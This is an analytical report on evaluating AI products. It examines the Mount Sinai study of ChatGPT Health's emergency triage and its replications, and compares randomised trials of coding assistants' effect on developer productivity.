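For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios from 21 fields. Each came in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and oxygen levels. That made 60 *vignettes*, or short written cases.

The team ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants by switching four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient had heard a misleading remark (such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This gave 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

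The answers used a four-level scale:

- A: care at home is enough
- B: a doctor's visit in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours
- D: the emergency department, now

To set the correct level, one author collected clinical guidelines for each scenario, and three physicians, all co-authors, then chose levels independently. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.90). They settled on a single correct level for half of the vignettes, called "clear" cases in the study, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

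The prompt resembled an exam. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It chose the right level in 93% of responses to B cases and 77% of responses to C cases, but only 35% for A and 48% for D. Most of the errors on A cases were advice to see a doctor within weeks, and none were advice to go to an emergency department. All 33 errors in the 64 responses to D cases were answers of C, which is the 52% reported in the news.

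### Four vignettes behind the 52%

Only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, and they describe just two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and *diabetic ketoacidosis*, a condition in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the errors for each vignette:

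| Vignette | Answers of C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the patient with ketoacidosis in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it had not recommended hospital for such patients.

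If the 64 responses were independent, the standard error would be √(0.516 × 0.484 / 64), or 6.2 percentage points. They are far from independent, because the 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness. The insurer's letters about one cancelled flight had the same problem, but less severely. If each vignette counts as one observation, the four error rates are 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%, with a standard deviation of about 44 points. The standard error of their average is then 44 / √4, or 22 points.

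The rate also depends on which emergencies the team chose. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Pooling them with the original responses would give 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%.

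Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the sets separate. They argue that the product recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. Its explanations offer some support. In the asthma case, it mentioned slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. However, two patients are weak evidence for a general pattern, and neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of the share of real emergencies the product would miss.

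Little of this reached the public. The study's abstract gives the 52% figure without the number of vignettes. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), was fairly careful and said the product may fail in "a significant number of serious cases". The trade press was blunter. Medical Economics titled its article *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

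### OpenAI's reply

Brianna Bower, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. It told Gizmodo that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk. It also said that only a limited number of people had access so far, whereas the study's abstract mentions millions of users.

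This objection concerns construct validity, and it is reasonable because the prompt ruled out behaviour that OpenAI says the product relies on. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered in their paper that their vignettes were complete and well organised, and that a product that fails on those is unlikely to do better with real patients, who leave things out.

Both arguments are plausible, and neither side had tested ChatGPT Health in conversation. OpenAI was best placed to do so, but its replies, as the press reported them, included no triage figures of its own.

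### The first replication: a large effect on one patient

Within weeks, three researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested the objection on other models. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. In one condition, the models received exam-style instructions like Mount Sinai's. In the other, they received only a message like one a patient might type and could answer in any format. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with the patient-style messages, a difference of 6.4 points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

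The more dramatic result came from an asthma case. The researchers gave each model the same clinical text 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times without one:

| Model | Sent to emergency care, forced letter | Sent to emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
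| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models gave sound advice in prose but failed the multiple-choice version. The researchers concluded that having to answer with a letter caused the failures. They suggested that ChatGPT Health's errors on ketoacidosis came from something in the product, since all five models had handled the researchers' own ketoacidosis case correctly every time.

The evidence was narrower than that conclusion. Twenty-five runs of one case show how a model treats that case, but they aren't equivalent to testing 25 patients, and the same limit applies to Mount Sinai's 16 variants of a case. In the supplementary results, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants of Mount Sinai's symptoms-only asthma prompt. When the researchers removed the exam instructions and ran one variant twice, its advice was one level less urgent both times, so the free format made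 the score worse in this test.

### The second replication: the effect changes sign

A later version of the paper added a second study, which used Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes without the misleading remarks and obstacles. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient's message, keeping the facts the same. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. The team then tested six models, varying the wording and the answer format separately.

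| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai's, exam instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text in a patient's words, the condition closest to ordinary use, scored lowest overall, 3.1 points below the original exam prompt. Its under-triage rate for emergencies was close to Mount Sinai's 52%. The original prompt had the lowest under-triage rate for emergencies, although the first version of the paper had blamed it for creating failures.

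The first study's gain of 6.4 points and the second's loss of 3.1 understate the conflict between them. The first study compared letters and prose for messages already in patients' words. In the second study's nearest comparison, the result fell from 84.4% to 78.7%, a loss of 5.7 points.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three reasons for the reversal. First, the cases were different. Language models had generated the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and one set of rewrites deliberately left out most of the measurements. Second, the first study had removed the answer format and other instructions together, so it could not separate their effects. Third, someone had to convert prose answers into letters before scoring them, and some of the advice was lost in that step.

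The third reason can't explain the reversal alone, because model judges did the translating in both studies. The cases probably mattered more. The researchers concede that the generated scenarios may contain wording that pushed models towards a particular answer. In the 25-run test, all five models sent the first study's asthma patient to emergency care every time they answered in free text, and in the main experiment they did so in 90% of their free-text replies. In the second study, the six models gave 12 free-text answers about Mount Sinai's symptoms-only asthma patient, and none sent the patient to emergency care. Because the effect depends so much on which asthma patient the researchers chose, estimating its size would require many more cases. The main statistical tests in both studies also did not account for many answers concerning the same case, so their p-values make the differences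 look more certain than they are.

The researchers weakened their claims accordingly. In the original title, they attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability". The later version has a narrower title, and in its text they say their work shows that measured accuracy depends on format, but not that the failures come from format instead of capability. They also say that their earlier claim, that natural interaction "rescues" triage, does not hold in general.

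### Turning advice into one of four letters

The same six models under-triaged 17% of emergencies in one format and 50% in another, partly because of how the researchers graded free-text answers. Two model judges read each answer and assigned it a letter from A to D. They were instructed to grade the main recommendation and disregard advice about what to do if things changed.

When a patient with ketoacidosis reported only symptoms, the models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges mostly graded this advice as C, which means "within 24 to 48 hours". D means "now", so advice to be seen today fits neither grade. When the researchers asked the same models to answer the same message with a single letter,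 the models chose D all 12 times.

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was same-day advice graded C. A rule that accepted same-day care would have cut the under-triage rate from 50% to zero for the same answers. Whether that rule would be medically right depends on the patient. Conditional advice is safe for someone who checks their glucose and acts on the result, but less safe for someone who reads "be seen today" and waits until evening.

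Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made the level of urgency depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. They support OpenAI's point that one reply is often only the start of an exchange. The patient never got to answer, so the free-text condition is not a test of natural use either.

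A physician checked 24 of the judges' decisions, most of them chosen because they were difficult. On the 15 disputed answers that the physician re-examined, the physician always read the advice the same way as at least one judge. But the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the range that the Mount Sinai team had accepted as correct in fewer than half of those cases. In particular, the physician did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

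That is one doctor's opinion of a selected sample, against the judgment of three physicians working from guidelines. Ramaswamy has said that anyone with medical training would send the asthma patient to an emergency department. He has good grounds for saying so about the version with measurements, because low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide suggest that the patient's breathing is beginning to fail. The symptoms-only version, which produced 15 of the 33 errors, kept the label of D without those measurements, so the case for D is weaker there.

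### What the replicators could not test

The Macquarie team did not test ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI had not made it available in Australia. They used the models through programming interfaces, which leave out whatever instructions, safety features and stored information OpenAI adds to the product. The 17% figure is only loosely comparable with Mount Sinai's 52%, because the two studies tested different systems and the second ran one variant of each vignette instead of 16.

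Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that if leading models recommend emergency care when free to answer in prose, the product's failures more plausibly come from OpenAI's configuration combined with the test format than from poor reasoning. Their second study weakens that premise, since free-text answers did worse on the emergencies. A simpler possibility is that the product missed emergencies because it ran on a weaker model than those the Macquarie team tested. Mount Sinai's records list the model behind ChatGPT Health as GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.

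They also showed how much a product's hidden instructions could affect its answers. In a single trial run, they put several paragraphs of instructions before each patient's message, asking the model to reason as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90%, the highest accuracy in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67%. OpenAI can write such instructions into ChatGPT Health, and an outsider who tests only the underlying model will not see their effect.

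One Mount Sinai finding concerns only the product, ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner with a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The team tested seven such scenarios, each with and without measurements. The banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. The requirement to answer with a letter is unlikely to explain the difference, because both versions included it.

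The researchers also said the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, but the counts in the supplement hardly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) where the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) where the patient did not. Nature Medicine published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies with the study as *Peer Review File*, in which the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. The evidence does show clearly that the banner was erratic, which is serious enough in a crisis feature. A replication that uses only the underlying models cannot confirm or refute this finding.

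### HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark

OpenAI had already built HealthBench, a benchmark for health conversations that includes emergency referral as one of its themes. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Physicians also wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include or avoid. A reply's score depends on which of these criteria it meets.

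Grading with a rubric suits conversational advice better than making the model choose a lettered answer. A model can get credit for asking about a glucose reading, or for telling the patient which result means they should go to hospital. The benchmark is also open, so outsiders can run it on any model and inspect the criteria. It covers far more than Mount Sinai's two emergency patients.

HealthBench has gaps of its own. Physicians listed types of situation, which the developers turned into synthetic conversations, so the messages did not come from patients looking for help. The score measures the quality of a reply, not what a person does after reading it. An average can also hide rare failures. The survey reports that performance fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing information. OpenAI could not have learned from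 a high HealthBench score how often the crisis banner in its product appears.

### What happens when people use the chatbot

Researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how members of the public use chatbots for medical help, a step that both HealthBench and the vignettes leave out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

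Each participant read a description of an illness as if it were their own, then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The team registered its plan in advance and collected 600 answers from each group.

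Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using one.

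In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all the conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

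In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI argued that conversation would improve on a single answer, while Ramaswamy and colleagues cited the Oxford study to argue that real users would make the results worse. For these three models, the evidence favours the Mount Sinai team's view. The participants could ask as many questions as they liked, but still did worse than a model given the whole scenario at once.

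The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 but did not publish it until February 2026, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o several times. Newer models may ask better questions, but their higher scores on medical exams would not prove it, because exam questions on the same conditions poorly predicted the Oxford study's results with real users. Tests in which a language model played the patient, a cheaper substitute for real users, were also poor predictors. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their results for individual scenarios bore little relation to those of real people. The human participants were healthy and imagining their symptoms, so the study does not show how a frightened patient would behave.

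### What peer review, open data and replication contributed

The reviewers for Nature Medicine spotted most of the weaknesses before publication. In the first round, one reviewer wrote that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would type and suggested letting the product answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels. The Macquarie team later ran essentially that experiment. The same reviewer noted that only four vignettes were clear emergencies, and added in the second round that the variants hardly changed the answers, so the product "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

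The authors acted on some of this. They described the study as a stress test, reported the number of vignettes at each level, and ran the textbook emergencies and five more suicide scenarios. They also replaced a title about "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" in general after another reviewer found it too broad. They listed the lack of a free-text format as a limitation rather than testing one. Peer review made the paper more informative for careful readers, but the 52% figure stayed in the abstract, so it did little for anyone who saw only that number. Review was also quick, and the paper was published about six weeks after the main test ended.

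Releasing the data did more to make the figure checkable. Ramaswamy and colleagues published every vignette, prompt and response, along with their code. Anyone can see that one asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the Macquarie team could run the exact prompts on other models. Outsiders can't make either kind of check on Thomson Reuters' figure of about 90% for its legal product. Open data also gives critics more to examine than a vendor's unsupported figure does, which can make the better-documented number look weaker.

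The replication showed that an outside check can also overreach. Its first version, in March, would have led a reader to conclude that the exam format created the failures. The replication team had also released its prompts and outputs, and it corrected itself after running a better test. The Mount Sinai researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The two teams' work supports the conclusion that, in January 2026, ChatGPT Health often gave an asthma patient less urgent advice than three physicians thought right and had an unreliable crisis banner, but it does not support a general rate of missed emergencies.

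*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a later, blinded comparison of related models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are far below the 52% reported for ChatGPT Health, but the cases, scoring rules and systems all differ, so they can't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved. The Mount Sinai team told Medical Economics that it would keep testing updated versions and extend the work to children, medication safety and languages other than English.

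Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a scripted conversation in which the evaluator prepares the patient's answers in advance, lets the model ask questions, and then scores its advice. This would address OpenAI's objection while keeping the test repeatable. Mount Sinai had the access to run it on ChatGPT Health itself, and OpenAI has it too.

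## Programming: company trials and independent trials of coding assistants

The legal and medical tests mostly graded what a system wrote. Buyers of a *coding assistant*, a product that suggests or writes computer code, usually want to know whether programmers finish sooner with it. The best way to find out is a *randomised trial*, in which random selection decides who may use the assistant, or on which tasks. The two groups of programmers or tasks then differ at the start only by chance.

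Three studies of coding assistants had very different results. In a vendor's own trial, programmers with an assistant needed 56% less time. University economists analysed trials inside three companies and found that users completed 26% more tasks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

None of these figures describes a current product. The first two efforts tested GitHub Copilot when it mostly completed code as a programmer typed. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to *agents*, programs in which a model edits files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the underlying models are also getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

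### A toy web server and 95 freelancers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Copilot in May and June 2022, just before it went on general sale. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and the fourth was at MIT. The vendor was therefore testing its own product, presumably at its own expense. The researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random.

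All participants had the same task, to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a file and returns the right reply. Timing ended when the program passed 12 automatic tests, which the participants could see but not alter. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Participants who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Copilot very probably saved time on this task, but the trial was too small to show whether it saved a quarter of the time or three quarters.

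The averages also leave out the people who did not finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish may differ. If the slowest programmers without Copilot were the most likely to give up, that group's average time would be too low, and the trial would understate the benefit of the vendor's own product.

The result is harder to generalise because participants did not have to understand an existing program or satisfy a colleague, and the authors acknowledge that they did not examine code quality. They still speculated about what a 55.8% gain would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cited the figure while arguing that Copilot's effect on productivity was sizable and growing.

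### Three companies, measured in pull requests

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied people doing their ordinary jobs. Four of the six authors were at Princeton, MIT and the Wharton School, and two, including Peng, were at Microsoft. An MIT initiative funded the two MIT authors. The companies ran the trials themselves to decide whether to adopt Copilot, then shared the data.

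The main outcome was the number of *pull requests* each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposal to add code to the main program, and a colleague normally reviews it first. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation.

| Company | Trial period | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
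| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | +26.1% | 10.3 | |

Microsoft randomly assigned Copilot to some developers individually and to others by team, while Accenture assigned it individually. At the manufacturer, everyone got Copilot within about six weeks and the lottery decided only which teams got it first, which left little time to compare teams with and without it. The combined figure weights each estimate by 1 / (standard error)², so the company with most of the developers contributes only 6% of the total weight. The 95% interval is 26.1 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 6% to 46%, so the result is much less conclusive than a sample of 4,867 developers suggests.

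The standard errors are large partly because many people ignored the offer. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers who could use Copilot had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the other group wanted Copilot too.

To estimate the effect on users, the economists used the lottery as an *instrument*. Suppose the offer raises output by 5% and the share of people using Copilot by 20 percentage points. If the offer affects output only by getting people to use Copilot, the effect on the people it persuaded is 5% / 0.20, or 25%. Dividing by 0.20 also makes the statistical noise five times as large. A manager who only offers the tool should expect a gain nearer 5%.

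The paper also gives a second, much lower estimate. When the economists compared changes in output between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who had not, without relying only on the lottery, the combined gain was 6.2%, with a standard error of just 1.7. They prefer the 26% estimate because people who choose to adopt a tool may differ from those who do not. That is a good reason, but 6.2% lies just inside the interval around 26%, so the trials do not show whether the gain was small or large.

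### What the economists gained and gave up

No university could have run these lotteries without the companies' cooperation. With it, the economists could randomly assign thousands of employees and study their real work over months. They also had usage records, which an ordinary customer account would not have provided, showing that 30 to 40% of the developers never tried Copilot.

In exchange, the economists gave up control of the design, which they describe as ad hoc and driven by business considerations. Microsoft decided when the trial ended, and Accenture abandoned a separate trial after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. The economists still report the abandoned trial's estimate, −39% with a standard error of 37 points, and say that including it would lower the combined gain to 21%. Publishing this result counts in favour of their independence, even though two of them worked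 for the vendor.

The economists did not have the proprietary code, so they had to judge its quality indirectly. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. The manufacturer supplied only pull-request data. The economists also could not disclose the median length of service at Microsoft, which they had used to separate newer from longer-serving staff.

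Unlike the Stanford legal team, the economists did not commit to an analysis in advance. Peng (2024) filed the registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, after the trials were over. An early preview of the project, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reported gains of 13 to 22% for Microsoft and 8 to 9% for Accenture, depending on the statistical method. Both final estimates were higher. The intervals are wide enough to include all these numbers, and the economists explain their final method well, but a plan filed in advance would have shown that they chose it before seeing the results. The abstract of the journal version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, includes a warning that results vary across the experiments.

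Researchers can also get data from a company that does not sell the product under test. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, uses records on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish could check the manuscript only for proprietary information. A fellowship from the payments company Stripe, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences paid for the research. Chen and Stratton did not assign the AI tools at random, but compared firms that adopted them at different times. This comparison is valid only if the early adopters would have developed like the late ones without the tools.

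### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR, which had no product to sell and no company workforce to study, recruited 16 developers of large *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

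The lottery drew tasks instead of people, so each developer worked both with and without AI:

- The developer listed real bug fixes and features that the project needed.
- For each one, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
- A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed.
- The developer did the work, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent.

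When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 for 246 tasks averaging two hours. Some university groups could raise that much.

Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin had by chance assigned slightly harder tasks to AI. METR corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

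log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here b is the difference in log time between tasks that the developers had expected to take equally long. A 19% increase in time corresponds to b ≈ 0.174, because e^0.174 ≈ 1.19.

Developers reported their own times, which could have introduced error. But on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' reports. In 54 recordings of work that was supposed to be done without AI, METR found three cases of someone using it.

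The small number of developers is a bigger weakness. The confidence interval for the slowdown started at 2%, and treating the 16 developers as a random sample from a larger population made it somewhat wider. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore only moderate. But the trial is strong evidence against the large time savings that outsiders expected. Before seeing the results, 34 economics experts predicted on average that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

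In the recordings, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their task time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which may explain some of the slowdown. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks they already knew well.

METR also looked for an effect of practice, and its results show how much one developer can change such a breakdown. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and actually had over 100 hours. Including that person would reduce the experienced group's gain to roughly zero.

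METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free usage. It relies on such access for projects like its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This reliance could put pressure on METR, but it did not keep METR from publishing an unflattering result about tools that ran mostly on Anthropic's models.

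### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but their measured time was 19% longer than without AI.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they needed. This may be partly because AI made the work more comfortable. Some said that working with it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A tool that makes work more pleasant can be worth having even if it saves no time, but customers who report that it saves time may still be wrong.

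The freelancers in the Copilot trial instead underestimated their productivity gain, putting it at 35%, well below the measured figure. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. Using the product for an hour or so had apparently taught people little about how much time it saved. Because people err in both directions, nobody can correct a customer survey by subtracting a fixed amount.

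### Why a stopwatch and a count can disagree

The three headline figures use different units, so the last column below converts them into work per hour. The conversion for the company trials is based on the assumption that working hours stayed the same.

| Evidence | Published result | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, set task | 55.8% less time | 126% more |
| Cui and colleagues, company trials | 26.1% more pull requests a week | 26% more |
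| Becker and colleagues, own projects | 19% more time | 16% less |

Results can differ even when they are measured in the same units. For example, a hypothetical programmer might work 40 hours a week, spending 8 on small, self-contained programs and 32 on changing old code she knows well. An assistant cuts the time she spends on the small programs by 56%, saving 4.5 hours, but checking its suggestions adds 10%, or 3.2 hours, to her work on the old code. She also starts to submit her work in five smaller pull requests a week instead of four.

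A trial with a set task would find that a programmer needs 56% less time with a coding assistant, while a trial on her old code would find that she needs 10% more. A count of her pull requests would show a 25% increase, although the same week's work takes only about 3% less time. All four figures would be correct, but they measure different things, and her employer probably cares most about the 3% saving.

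Cui and colleagues defend counting pull requests by arguing that a company's customs keep their size fairly stable. That was plausible for the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, but is more doubtful for agents, which can produce code much faster than people can review it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in software releases. *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the figures for agents that work alongside a developer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

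Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but completed tasks and projects did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the larger figures, so a buyer should ask which stage of the work a percentage refers to.

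### Unusual developers and convenient tasks

A vendor could object that METR studied an unrepresentative group. Its developers were experts on large, old programs, where an assistant can help least, and they had split longer jobs into tasks of two hours or less. METR says in its paper that the results may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code. In the company trials, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, which also supports the objection.

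The objection limits METR's result to people like those it studied, but it also applies to the vendor's trial. Most of the freelancers in that trial were aged 25 to 34 and came from India and Pakistan, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. They are no more like the staff of a large American bank than METR's experts are. An employer would learn most from the trial whose programmers and code were most like its own.

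The opposite objection, that vendors choose tasks their product does well, fits the 2022 trial. Becker and colleagues point out that its task, writing a basic web server, is unrepresentative of most programming and probably resembles much of the text that models train on. Participants could also see the tests, and nobody reviewed the quality of their code. These conditions suit a tool that produces plausible code quickly.

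Google's trial on its own staff used a task closer to real work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex company task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. That is less than half the 55.8% saving in the Copilot trial, though the tools and programmers differed too. In the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer, nobody chose tasks for Copilot, and the combined estimate was still positive. The choice of task may explain why the saving in the Copilot trial was so high, but it can't explain every gain that vendors have measured.

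METR's trial had a further selection problem, because developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to join if they had to do half their tasks without it. METR heard no such concern while recruiting in early 2025, but one developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for this reason.

### Developers who would not work without AI

This had become a serious problem by METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. The trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

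METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

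This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%, even if the lottery is fair. A larger sample does not help, because the missing tasks never enter the lottery.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Agents made timing harder, since developers would start one and work on something else while it ran. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

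METR listed several possible changes to the design. Higher pay and short, intensive sessions might persuade more people to accept the rules. Assigning AI by person instead of by task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to withhold, but would make recruitment harder and the estimate less precise. METR could also return to set tasks, but would lose the realism that distinguished its first trial.

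### The newest estimates

A survey avoids the problem of refusals, but it relies on workers' beliefs about their own productivity, which may be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, someone may use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days, but the chart may not be worth days of work.

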